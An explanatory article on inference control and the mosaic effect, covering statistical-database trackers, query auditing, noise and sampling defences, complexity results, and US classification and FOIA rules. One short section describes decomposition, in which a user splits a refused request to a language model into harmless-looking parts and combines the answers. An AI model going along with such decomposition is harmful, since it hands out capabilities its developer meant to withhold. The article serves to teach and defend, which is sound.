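# Inference control and the mosaic effect: how harmless answers add up to a harmful disclosure

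## How can harmless pieces of information add up to a harmful whole?

Inference control is a set of methods for stopping people from deducing protected information from answers they are allowed to have. Statistical agencies need it because they publish figures about people whose individual records they have promised to keep confidential. Governments face a similar problem when they release unclassified documents about secret work, as do companies whose language models refuse some requests and answer others. In each case, a reviewer can find nothing wrong with any single item and still let the protected information out, because readers can combine the items.

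*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An invented university college has twelve employees and a database that gives out totals. Someone asks for the combined salary of all the employees and gets $194,000, then asks for the combined salary of everyone except female professors of computer science and gets $179,000. Two head counts, 12 and 11, confirm that the second total leaves out exactly one person, Dodd, so her salary is the difference, $15,000.

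Neither total reveals anyone's salary on its own. Each covers at least eleven people, and a payroll clerk asked to approve one of them would have no reason to object. The asker learns Dodd's salary only by subtracting one total from the other, outside the database, where its owner will never see it. The asker also had to know beforehand that Dodd is a woman who teaches computer science.

People can learn private information just by comparing published figures, without asking clever questions. Suppose a firm publishes its total payroll in March and again in April, and the only change is that one employee left. The two figures differ by that employee's pay. Adam and Wortmann warned in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989) that frequent new versions of a database let people exploit the differences between versions in ways that are hard to foresee.

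### Queries and disclosure

The college's payroll system is a statistical database, which answers questions about groups of records and is meant to keep each individual record confidential. Some databases answer only statistical questions, while others also let certain users see individual records. In Adam and Wortmann's hospital example, physicians may read a patient's whole record, but researchers may see only counts and averages.

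To query such a database, a user specifies a condition, such as "female and in computer science", and requests a statistic, such as a count or a sum, for the records that satisfy it. Those records are the query set. The person who asked about Dodd used query sets of twelve and eleven records.

Disclosure happens when someone can work out a confidential fact about an individual from one or more answers. Adam and Wortmann distinguish exact disclosure, where the person learns the value itself, from partial disclosure, where the person only gets a better estimate or rules something out. In their example, a snooper wants to learn about a patient, Mr. X, who is 42 and works for a company called ABC. The snooper asks how many 42-year-old men employed by ABC the hospital has treated, and the answer is one. The snooper then asks how many of those men were diagnosed with schizophrenia. If the answer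 is still one, the snooper has learned Mr. X's diagnosis. If it is zero, the snooper has learned that Mr. X does not have schizophrenia, which is a partial disclosure of medical information he never agreed to share.

Refusing queries about very few people would stop the snooper at the hospital, but not the person who wanted Dodd's salary, whose two questions were about nearly everybody. Refusing queries about nearly everybody as well would not prevent such disclosures, because Denning and colleagues showed that users can almost always get around both limits with a tracker. A tracker is a permitted query condition that lets a user compute the answer to a forbidden query from the answers to permitted ones.

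Published tables can disclose as much as answers to queries. Adam and Wortmann repeat a 1971 account of a purely statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors that the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association in 1963. The bureau had sorted the doctors into more than two dozen categories and divided each category by specialty and area of residence. With so few doctors spread across so many groups, a reader could identify individuals.

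### The inference problem and the aggregation problem

Designers of databases for classified material met the same difficulty in a second form. *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, discusses both forms. The inference problem arises when someone can deduce a particular protected fact from permitted ones. Dodd's salary is an example. We can name the protected fact and trace the exact steps that lead to it.

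The aggregation problem arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. It is much harder to say what the secret is in this case. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the agency means to hide the total size of its staff, the size of particular offices, or the presence of people with special skills, and they insist that someone has to settle this before writing a rule. Otherwise there is no principled way to decide how many pages an outsider may see. They report the same trouble with a list of US Army units, each of them unclassified, because it is difficult to get anyone to decide how many units can appear together before the list becomes secret.

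Aggregation and inference problems overlap. Most rules that classify a collection because of its size exist to block some inference that a reader could draw from it, so an aggregation problem often becomes an inference problem once someone specifies the fact to be protected. In both, passwords and software work as intended, and users see only what they have permission to see. The "mosaic effect" is the general term for the rise in sensitivity when someone combines separately harmless pieces of information.

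### The families of protection

Dodd's salary is a convenient test for the main kinds of defence.

Query restriction means refusing some questions according to a fixed rule. A rule against small query sets would allow both payroll totals, but a rule against heavily overlapping ones would block the second, which shares eleven records with the first. Query auditing means recording earlier answers and checking what a new answer would reveal when combined with them. An auditor would release the $194,000 total and then refuse the $179,000 one, though it would have released the second to someone who had asked only for that total.

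Suppression means leaving a value out of a publication, so the college would print one total and leave the other blank. Coarsening means publishing less detail. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives rounding and grouping ages into ranges as examples. If the college rounded to the nearest $50,000, both totals would be $200,000 and the difference between them would be zero. If it rounded to the nearest $10,000, the totals would be $190,000 and $180,000, and the asker could still conclude that Dodd earns no more than $20,000, which is a partial disclosure.

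Noise infusion means randomly changing the data or the statistics. The college could add a random amount to each total, and the subtraction would then give a wrong salary. Record swapping, an older method that the Census Bureau counts as noise, exchanges details between the records of similar households in different places. A newer method, differential privacy, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the results.

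In practice, these families differ in how they damage the answers. Query restriction gives accurate answers but leaves some queries unanswered, as InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* explains, whereas a system that perturbs its data or its output can answer every query approximately. Adam and Wortmann concluded in 1989 that no single method prevented both exact and partial disclosure. They were willing to accept a method that ruled out exact disclosure and forced a snooper to collect many answers before getting a close estimate. The choice is still in dispute. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* made coarsening the preferred method for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, left suppression as a last resort, and banned noise.

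### State secrets and requests for records

In the United States, two bodies of rules govern who may see federal government documents. Classification is the official marking of information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, still set the classification rules in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The level depends on the expected harm: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The order's text, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), also requires the official who classifies information to be able to identify or describe the damage.

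By contrast, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives any person a right, enforceable in court, to federal agency records. CSOSA's *FOIA*, a summary from the agency that supervises offenders in the District of Columbia, lists nine exemptions, the first of which protects classified records. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that for this exemption to apply, officials must have actually classified the information under the order's procedures, even if it was eligible for classification.

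US secrecy rules address the accumulation of harmless facts in two ways, which the Department of Justice's training slides, *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*, illustrate with two invented employees. Ignacio, an intern, compiles unclassified facts about terrorism into a report, and his superiors notice that the combination reveals something sensitive. They may classify the report, which is called classification by compilation. Faisal, who handles FOIA requests, has a log of tracking numbers, dates and abbreviated place names. The log reveals nothing sensitive, even as a whole, but he realises that a member of the public could match it with information already in circulation. To withhold it, he would rely on the mosaic theory, the legal argument that a harmless item may stay secret because an adversary could combine it with others. The US government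 has used that argument increasingly often since the September 11 attacks, according to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*.

### Language models that refuse

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to written requests. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and often add separate filters that screen requests and replies. A user who meets a refusal may try decomposition, which means splitting the task into requests that each look acceptable and then combining the answers. As in the payroll example, the combining happens where the developer can't see it. But the developer is trying to withhold a capability rather than a single confidential entry, and how much a set of ordinary answers adds to someone's capability depends on what that person could already do.

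### Five questions for every setting

A payroll office, a census bureau, an intelligence agency and a model developer all have to work out what they are protecting, who remembers past answers, what the asker already knows, who shares answers with whom, and how much a refusal harms honest users.

What is being protected comes first because the rest depends on it. When it is a definite value, such as a salary, one can sometimes prove that a set of answers does or does not reveal it. Such a proof isn't possible for the telephone book, which has no definite value to protect, and it may not be possible for a dangerous capability either.

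The second payroll total is dangerous only in the hands of someone who already has the first, so a system that judges each query separately cannot detect the danger. The natural solution is to keep a history of each user's queries, but this takes a lot of resources, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. An agency that publishes tables for everyone must consider everything it has ever released.

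It is usually hardest to establish what the asker already knows. Adam and Wortmann observe that a protection method works better the more it accounts for each user's outside knowledge, but the guardian can seldom find out what that is. Many researchers therefore assume that people reason only from what is in the database, which Ashby and colleagues call a closed-world assumption. Real adversaries also use specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense, so a proof that relies on this assumption does not apply to them.

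Even if a service keeps a complete history of each user's queries, users can get around it by sharing answers. Suppose one person asks for the total of all twelve salaries and a friend asks for the total of eleven of them. Each history contains only one harmless query, but the two can subtract their totals to find the remaining salary. The University of Waterloo slides make the general point that people can combine information outside the database by talking to each other. One person with two accounts can do the same thing alone. A history is therefore useful only for linkable requests, those that the service can tell come from the same user.

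Finally, protections against inference also affect users with no bad intentions, who are the majority. Denning and colleagues warned that severe limits on query sets would make a database useless for statistics without making its records secure. In a military network, a list of every circuit that is out of service could show an enemy where to strike, but Ashby and colleagues point out that it would be impractical to treat news of each single outage as sensitive. The Census Bureau says that coarsening and suppression can remove detail especially for small areas and small population groups. Confidentiality risks are highest for these same communities, so they may be both the most exposed to disclosure and the ones that lose the most information about themselves.

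## Why does it fail to refuse only the queries about small groups?

The simplest way to restrict queries is to limit the size of the query set, the records that satisfy a query's condition. For a database of n records, the owner picks a number k, and the system answers a query only if its query set contains at least k and at most n − k records. With 100 employees and k = 10, the system answers queries about groups of 10 to 90 people and refuses the rest.

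The lower limit stops the snooper at the hospital. The upper limit stops the subtraction that exposed Dodd's salary, since a very large group leaves out only a few people. Withholding only the overall total wouldn't prevent that subtraction because, as Denning points out in her textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982), a user can rebuild it by adding the total for any permitted group to the total for everyone else. In practice, according to InformIT, systems let users see statistics for the whole database.

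The rule fails because a user can add other people to a small group until it is large enough to query, then subtract those people's contribution from the answer. The rule takes little computation, because the system only has to count the records and doesn't need to remember earlier queries.

### Tracking one person

Jan Schlörer, of the University of Ulm, found the original version of this trick, the individual tracker. Suppose a user knows that only one person satisfies a condition C, and that C has two parts, A and B. For Dodd, A is "female" and B is "professor of computer science". The system refuses to answer about "A and B", but it may well answer about A, and about "A and not B". The only people in the larger group who are missing from the smaller one are those who satisfy C, so

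q(C) = q(A) − q(A and not B),

where q stands for a count or a sum. The condition "A and not B" is the tracker.

Denning and colleagues tried this on their twelve-person college with k = 2, so the system answered only queries about groups of two to ten people. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The head counts, 5 and 4, confirm that she is the only female computer science professor.

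Schlörer's method used only counts, so the user had to guess a salary and test it. To test $25,000, the user asks how many women either are not computer science professors or earn $25,000. The answer is 4, the same as for the tracker alone, so Dodd does not earn $25,000. When the guess is $15,000, the answer rises to 5, so that is her salary. Palme showed that subtracting one sum from another gives the salary without guessing.

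The individual tracker works only if the attacker has a description that fits just one person. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science finds two such women and can't tell which of them earns $15,000. The attacker also has to build a new tracker for each target.

### One tracker for everybody

Denning and colleagues removed the need for a fresh tracker. Their general tracker is any condition T that at least 2k and at most n − 2k records satisfy. It needn't have anything to do with the target. If C picks out fewer than k records, then

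q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

Someone who satisfies C belongs to both of the groups whose sums the user adds, so the user counts that person twice. Anyone else belongs to exactly one of them, depending on whether they satisfy T. The two sums therefore add up to the total for the whole database plus the total for C. The two subtractions remove the total for the whole database, which leaves the total for C.

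The system will answer all four queries. T has at most n − 2k records and C adds fewer than k, so "C or T" has fewer than n − k. It cannot be too small either, since T alone has at least 2k. The same is true of "C or not T", because "not T" also has between 2k and n − 2k records.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and k = 10. A general tracker must match 20 to 80 people. The user picks a condition T that 45 employees satisfy, such as "works in the northern office". The target works elsewhere. The payrolls below are in thousands of dollars.

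| Query | People covered | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| T | 45 | 2,700 |
| not T | 55 | 3,300 |
| C or T | 46 | 2,795 |
| C or not T | 55 | 3,300 |

The last two payrolls total 6,095 and the first two total 6,000, so the target earns the difference, 95. The same arithmetic on the head counts, 46 + 55 − 100 = 1, shows that only one person fits the description. Every query covers about half the firm, as far as possible from the sizes the system refuses.

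In this case the user could have stopped after two queries. Anyone who knows that the target works outside the northern office can subtract 2,700 from 2,795. Adam and Wortmann use this shortcut on their hospital patient, Mr. X, with the female patients as the padding. The snooper counts the women, then counts "women, or 42-year-old men employed by ABC". If the second count is higher by one, the extra person is Mr. X. The snooper then adds "diagnosed with schizophrenia" to the description of the men and checks whether the count still includes him.

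Users who don't know whether the target is in T need the full formula, which takes four queries when C is small. A user who doesn't know whether the system refused C for being too small or too large needs at most five, by Denning's count, because if the system also refuses "C or T", then C is too large and a similar formula gives the answer. The user can reuse the totals for T and "not T" for every later target, so each salary after the first takes only two more sums, provided the user has a description that singles the person out.

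A general tracker lets a user compute any forbidden statistic without knowing anything about the people in the database, but linking that statistic to a named person takes outside knowledge. Schlörer sampled 100 records from a medical database of more than 30,000 and found that none could be singled out with fewer than four characteristics. About half could be singled out with seven or fewer, and nearly all with ten or fewer.

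### How hard are trackers to find?

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds. In the firm of 100, that means at least 21 kinds of employee, distinguished by any mix of department, grade, sex or other characteristics. Users can then join some of the kinds with "or" to make a group of the right size. With fewer kinds, there may be no tracker. For example, if k = 2 and eight records fall into four kinds of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5, a tracker would need exactly four records, and no combination of the kinds has four.

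Such uniform databases are of little use to a statistician, though. The more varied the people in a database, the more a statistician can learn from it and the more likely it is to contain a tracker, which Denning and colleagues called ironic.

Finding a tracker takes little effort. The 1979 paper cites a calculation by Schlörer that if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible query sets are trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. Real data are less evenly distributed, and the paper notes that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. Denning's textbook gives better evidence, from a search method she and Schlörer devised. The search starts with one group that is too small and another that is too large, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second by a form of binary search until either falls in the right range. The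 number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable groups, and on a medical database one or two queries were often enough.

### Tighter limits on size

Raising k above n/4 makes a general tracker impossible, but in the firm the owner could then answer only queries about groups of 26 to 74 people. That rules out about half of all possible group sizes, which Denning thought was probably too many for most statistical work.

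It still isn't enough. Denning and colleagues described a double tracker, which works for values of k up to n/3. It consists of two conditions, T and U, such that everyone who satisfies T also satisfies U. T must cover between k and n − 2k records, and U between 2k and n − k. For a small set C,

q(C) = [q(C or T) − q(T)] + [q(U) − q(U without those in both C and T)].

The first bracket gives the part of C outside T, and the second gives the part inside it. At the college with k = 4, the system answers only queries about groups of four to eight people, and no general tracker exists. But all four members of the mathematics department are among the college's eight professors, so "mathematics" and "professor" form a double tracker. Denning and colleagues used it to work out that Dodd had given $50 in political contributions. A double tracker attack needs at most seven queries.

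They left open what happens when k lies between n/3 and n/2. Schlörer later answered this with union trackers, which are sets of non-overlapping conditions that a user can choose between so that the padding never includes the target. Union trackers extend the two-query shortcut and can work even when the system answers only about groups of roughly half the database. They are harder to apply than other kinds of tracker, but Denning took them as proof that controls on size alone were "doomed to failure".

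### Judging queries one at a time

The rule fails because it is applied to each query separately, not because of the choice of k. Each of the four payroll queries is harmless by itself, and such a rule cannot control what a set of queries reveals unless its author has already made sure that every combination of permitted answers is safe.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton explained in *Secure Databases* (1979) why the usual tools of computer security do not deal with this. An operating system can split a complicated request into accesses to separate files and decide on each one independently. They argued that a database's decision has to depend on what the user has already learned.

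One attempt to avoid keeping a history was to check each query more thoroughly. Friedman and Hoffman proposed that before answering a query about women in engineering, for example, the system should also check the sizes of the groups that the answer would expose by subtraction: women outside engineering, men in engineering and men outside it. This blocks many tracker attacks, but the number of groups doubles with each characteristic in the query, so a query with ten characteristics requires 1,024 checks. Denning showed that even then a user can work out the answer for a forbidden group by combining more queries. If the only secret is how much the women in one department earn, the user can ask separately about the women in each of the other departments and subtract those amounts from the total for all women.

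Partitioning makes all the combinations safe. The owner divides the records into fixed blocks of two or more people, and the system answers only about whole blocks or unions of them. However someone adds and subtracts the answers, they get totals for blocks, never for one person. But real data contain many people who resemble nobody else, and merging them with others destroys detail. Adam and Wortmann report that the loss can exceed half the information when a database has few records for its number of categories. The owner also has to maintain the blocks constantly if people join and leave.

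### Limiting the overlap between queries

Trackers depend on query sets that share most of their records. In the firm, "T" and "C or T" have 45 people in common. Dobkin and colleagues therefore studied a rule under which each query covers exactly k records and no two queries share more than r.

They proved that a user who starts out knowing nobody's value needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries to learn one. To isolate one salary, the user has to cancel all the others, so every other person included must appear in at least two queries. The first query includes k − 1 other people, and each later query can repeat at most r of them. With k = 10 and r = 1, the minimum is ten queries. Each salary the user already knows lowers the bound, because the user doesn't need another query to cancel it.

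A minimum of ten queries is not much protection, and the paper also describes an attack that needs fewer than twice that many. For r = 1, the attack takes 2k − 1 queries. When k = 10, that is 19 queries on a database of at least 91 records, so the firm of 100 is large enough.

A user can arrange 90 of the target's colleagues in nine rows of ten and ask for the payroll of each row. Then, for each of the ten columns, the user asks for the payroll of its nine people plus the target. A row and a column share one person, two columns share only the target, and two rows share nobody, so the system permits every query. The sum of the ten column answers includes each colleague's salary once and the target's ten times. Subtracting the nine row answers leaves 950, which is ten times the target's salary, so the target earns 95.

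This attack is harder to carry out than a tracker. The user has to control who is in each group, and if the system accepts only descriptions such as "female and in sales", the user must know enough about all 91 people to compose the groups. Denning thought a database might in practice be safe from someone attempting it by hand. With k = 10 and r = 1, no sequence of queries can isolate a value in a database of fewer than 55 records. In 1982 it was still not known whether an attack exists for databases of between 55 and 90 records.

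Medians, like sums, can reveal one person's data. Suppose two groups share only one student, every student in them has a different grade average, and the system reports a median of 3.4 for both. The small overlap lets an attacker conclude that the shared student has the 3.4, since no other student belongs to both groups.

The rule also severely restricts honest users. Someone who has asked for the total salary of all employees can ask almost nothing else, because that group contains every other group. Nobody can get figures for both men and male biology students, or both the row and column totals of an ordinary table. The system also has to compare each new query with every earlier one. Adam and Wortmann note that several users can still defeat the rule by cooperating, because the system checks each user's history separately, and that for typical values of k and r the minimum number of queries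 is no practical obstacle. Denning and Schlörer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), dismissed overlap control as having "no practical interest".

The rule compares queries in pairs, but the attack on the firm combines 19 of them. Detecting the attack requires query auditing, which considers all the earlier answers together.

### Answering from a random sample

All these attacks require the user to know exactly which records went into each answer. *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) proposed preventing this by computing each answer from a random sample of the matching records. The system keeps each matching record with probability p and draws a different sample for every query. Census offices had long released small samples of their data, such as one record in a thousand from the 1960 US census, but Denning's samples were large to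 keep the answers accurate. With p = 0.9375, the system leaves out about one matching record in sixteen.

For a group of m people, the typical relative error in a count is the square root of (1 − p)/(pm). At p = 0.9375, this falls below 1 percent once a group has more than 667 people, so honest users who study large groups hardly notice the error.

A tracker magnifies the error because it finds a small number by subtracting large ones. In the firm, a count of 46 people would typically be off by nearly 4 percent. The same percentage error in the payroll of 2,795 would be more than 100, which is larger than the salary the user is looking for. Denning tested this with 50 random tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases. The estimated frequencies were wrong by 222 percent on average with 100 records, and by 759 percent with 1,000. The attack was less accurate on a larger database because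 the totals it subtracted were larger.

The user can then ask again and average the answers so that the errors cancel. Denning blocked exact repeats by deriving the sample from the wording of the query, so the same query always gets the same answer. But a user can describe one group in many ways, and each wording produces a new sample. "Men aged 50 or over" are also "people who are neither female nor under 50", and the user can add an empty category, such as pregnant men, without changing the group.

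A user needs about 15m(1 − p)/p equivalent queries to estimate a count to within one person with 95 percent confidence. For a group of 100, that is about 1,500 queries when p = 0.5, but only 100 when p = 0.9375. Averages take more work. By Denning's estimate, learning one person's value to within 10 percent through a group of 100 takes over 850 estimates at p = 0.9375. She judged that enough to stop a person typing queries by hand, but warned that a computer might generate them systematically. That warning matters far more now than it did in 1980, and researchers have since studied how much noise a given number of answers requires.

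Random samples don't replace the size rule either. When p is high, a group of one or two people usually enters the sample whole, so the system must still refuse queries about very small groups. Denning and Schlörer therefore valued the size rule in combination with other controls, even though it is easy to defeat on its own.

They also looked for ways to make equivalent queries return the same answer. Translating every query into a standard form is too slow if users can write any logical condition, but easy if the system accepts only conditions joined by "and". Alternatively, the system can derive the sample from the records in the group instead of from the query's wording. A reworded query then returns the same answer, but a user can still split the group. The number of women is the number under 20 plus the number aged 20 or over, and also the number who are pregnant plus the number who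 are not. Each split gives a new estimate from different samples, and no two of the queries are equivalent. Denning suggested that the system might have to monitor users for systematic patterns in their queries to detect this.

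## Can a system check the query history before it answers?

Researchers proposed query auditing in the 1970s, and it takes two forms. Offline auditing checks whether a finished list of queries and answers has disclosed anyone's value. Online auditing checks each query as it arrives to see whether answering it would disclose a value. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, points out that an offline auditor can only detect a breach, whereas an online one can prevent it. The obvious way to build an online auditor is to add the true answer to the history, run the offline check, and refuse to answer if the check finds a disclosure, but with some kinds of data the refusal itself can reveal information.

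### Sums as rows of a matrix

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, developed an efficient auditor for sums, called Audit Expert. It treats every answered query as an equation. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo earn $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and a user has asked for two totals. Each query becomes a row in a matrix, with a 1 for everyone it covers and a 0 for everyone else.

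| Query | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 130 |

The user can multiply these answers by any numbers and add the results. Doing the same to the rows gives the weight of each salary in the total. The span is the set of all rows the user can make this way. The user can work out Ann's salary if and only if the span contains her unit vector, (1, 0, 0), because that row represents her salary alone.

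Taking a times the first row plus b times the second gives (a, a + b, b). To get Ann's unit vector, a must be 1 and b must be 0, but then the middle entry is 1 instead of 0. Cleo's fails in the same way. Ben's requires a and b to both be 0, but then the middle entry is 0 instead of 1. So the user can't work out anyone's salary from the two answers. If Ann earned t, Ben would earn 110 − t and Cleo 20 + t, and the two totals would be the same whatever t was. In general, if a person's unit vector lies outside the span, linear algebra guarantees that the salaries can be changed in a way that alters that person's salary but leaves every answer the same.

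Now the user asks for the sum of Ann's and Cleo's salaries. The new row is (1, 0, 1), and adding it to the first row and subtracting the second gives (2, 0, 0). The same arithmetic on the answers, 110 + 120 − 130, gives 100, which is twice Ann's salary, so the auditor must refuse the query.

Audit Expert finds this out by elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, rather than by searching through combinations. Elimination simplifies the matrix so that any disclosed value appears as a row with a single nonzero entry. If a new query's row is in the span of the stored rows, the user could already have calculated the answer, so the auditor gives it and stores nothing. The stored rows are all independent, so there can never be more of them than there are records, as Shieh and Lin (1999) note in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*. The matrix for a fixed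 group of people therefore stops growing, however many questions a user asks.

This test stops the attacks that defeat simpler rules. The 19-query attack on the firm of 100 reveals a salary only when all 19 answers are combined, so the auditor would answer the first 18 queries and refuse the last, regardless of their order.

The test depends only on who was in each group, not on the salaries. A user who knows the groups could run the same calculation and predict every refusal, so with sums of this kind the user learns nothing from a refusal.

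### When values have limits

The test assumes that a salary could be any number, even a negative one. If users know that values have limits, they can learn more than the test detects. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, gives an example in which a user learns that product models A and C sold 200 units together, and that A and B sold 4,200. Sales can't be negative, so A sold at most 200, and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. That range is less than 5 percent of B's sales, yet Audit Expert would release both totals because they don't reveal any model's exact sales. Even one answer can narrow the possible values. If two values between 1 and 3 add up to 5, each must be at least 2.

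To prevent this, an auditor can calculate the smallest and largest value for each record that fit all the answers and limits, and refuse to answer if the two are too close. Each calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This method is still far slower than Audit Expert. For m queries on n records, Li and colleagues give a bound proportional to mn^5.5, compared with mn² for Audit Expert. With 100 records, the first bound is ten million times the second, ignoring constant factors.

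### Maximums, counts and whole numbers

Queries are easy to audit if they ask only for maximums. Shmatikov gives an example in which the largest value among records 1 and 2 is 9, and the largest among records 1 and 3 is 4. Record 1 can't exceed 4, so record 2 must be 9. Records 1 and 3 remain uncertain because either could be 4. In general, the system finds the lowest reported maximum that applies to each record. An answer discloses a value when it is the lowest maximum for exactly one record in its group.

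Mixing maximums with sums makes the problem hard. If the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries is 60, then either Ann earns 60 and Ben earns at most 60, or the reverse. A sum that involves one of them may rule out one of these cases, so the auditor has to keep track of both. Twenty such maximums, each for a separate pair, leave more than a million combinations of cases. Francis Chin proved in 1986 that the mixed problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

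Even sum queries alone become hard to audit if the attribute can only be yes or no. Shmatikov's slides give an example with four variables, which could record whether patients W, X, Y and Z have a certain diagnosis. The database reports that exactly one of X, Y and W has it, exactly one of Y and Z has it, and exactly one of X and Z has it. The last two counts imply that X and Y have the same status, since each is the opposite of Z. If both had the diagnosis, the first count would be at least two, so neither has it, and W and Z do. The three counts disclose all four patients' status, but the matrix test does not detect this. There is no unit vector in the span of the counts, because the equations also have fractional solutions, such as a half for X, Y and Z and zero for W.

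Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that deciding whether a set of counts discloses someone's yes/no value is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Here, two versions of the database that fit every answer but differ on a diagnosis prove that the diagnosis is still secret. Nobody knows an equally short way to prove disclosure that works in every case.

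Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, give a short proof that auditing is hard. It starts from an NP-complete puzzle with many groups of three switches, where exactly one switch in every group must be on. If each switch represents a person and "on" means yes, each group becomes a query that counts one yes among three people, so a query history can contain any such puzzle. The proof then adds one more person, whom no query covers. If the puzzle has a solution, this person's value could be yes or no, so the answers don't disclose it. If the puzzle has no solution, no database fits the answers, and the formal definition counts the value as disclosed because no two solutions disagree about it. An auditor that could always decide quickly whether a value is disclosed could therefore quickly decide whether the puzzle has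 a solution.

The problem remains hard even though a real database never gives contradictory answers. One can add a master switch to any such puzzle so that it has an obvious solution when the switch is on, and solving it with the switch off means solving the original. The answers are then consistent, and an auditor that could tell whether they determine the switch's position could again tell whether the original puzzle has a solution.

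Kleinberg and colleagues found an important exception. If the records have a fixed order, such as by age, and every query covers an unbroken stretch of that order, an auditor can decide in polynomial time. Li and colleagues extended this to whole numbers in general. The running total at each age is the sum of the values from the youngest person up to that age. A query about people aged 30 to 45 gives the difference between two running totals, and one person's value is the difference between two neighbouring ones. When all the constraints have this form and all the answers and limits are whole numbers, the smallest and largest possible values of each record are whole numbers too. The auditor can therefore solve the linear programs without requiring whole numbers and still get the right result. The patients' example doesn't fit this pattern, since no ordering of the four puts all three groups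 in unbroken stretches. Auditing is already hard when queries cover ranges in two dimensions, such as age and income.

### What hardness does and doesn't imply

These worst-case results mean that no method is fast on every possible history unless P equals NP, but ordinary histories may not be difficult. Li and colleagues point out that people routinely solve whole-number problems with techniques such as branch-and-bound, which discards large groups of possibilities at once, and that an auditor could use these techniques too.

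An auditor can also use a quick test that refuses some safe queries along with the unsafe ones. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed one for yes/no data. For every person, it looks for someone with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged, so if everyone has such a partner, the answers disclose nobody's value. To see how the test can refuse a safe query, suppose one count would show that exactly one of X and Y has a diagnosis, and a second that exactly one of Y and Z does. Either Y alone has it or X and Z both do, so all three diagnoses would still be secret. The test would block the second count anyway, because no two of these patients appear in exactly the same queries.

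Treating yes/no values as ordinary numbers is also quick, but it refuses too few queries and would have released all four diagnoses in the earlier example. Li and colleagues note that an auditor still guarantees protection if it refuses too many queries, but not if it refuses too few.

Researchers are less certain than they were about how slow an exact audit must be. Whether P equals NP remains open, but researchers often estimated running times using an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published refutations, as Lance Fortnow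 recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. A month later, Mazor and Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

We therefore can't assume that an exact audit takes exponential time. If each query covers only a few people, its answer translates directly into the kind of conditions that OpenAI's algorithm handles, so an audit of yes/no data can take less than exponential time. Statisticians usually want answers about large groups, though, and translating those requires many extra variables. Fortnow notes that a similar growth in variables keeps the algorithm from improving on known methods for the travelling salesman problem. The algorithm makes no practical difference to audits of either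 kind. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Keeping the history

Even the easy test for sums takes a lot of computation on a large database. Audit Expert's time per query grows with the square of the number of records, from about 10,000 steps for the firm of 100 to a trillion for a million people. Each user also needs a separate matrix. Adam and Wortmann thought these requirements made auditing impractical except on a dedicated, centralised database with few users and one confidential attribute, but they thought it was too early to give up on the method.

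Chin and colleagues reduced the time needed to audit sums over one-dimensional ranges. While the history is short, that time grows only in proportion to the number of records. Companies' data-analysis systems often accept only range queries, but they have to answer within seconds, and Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003), in *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, judged auditing too slow for them. They also showed that limiting users to ranges doesn't remove the need for an audit. In their table of salary adjustments, Alice, Bob and Mary are next to each other. An analyst who asks for the total for all three and then the total for Bob and Mary gets −500 and −1,500, and can subtract the second from the first to find that Alice's adjustment was 1,000.

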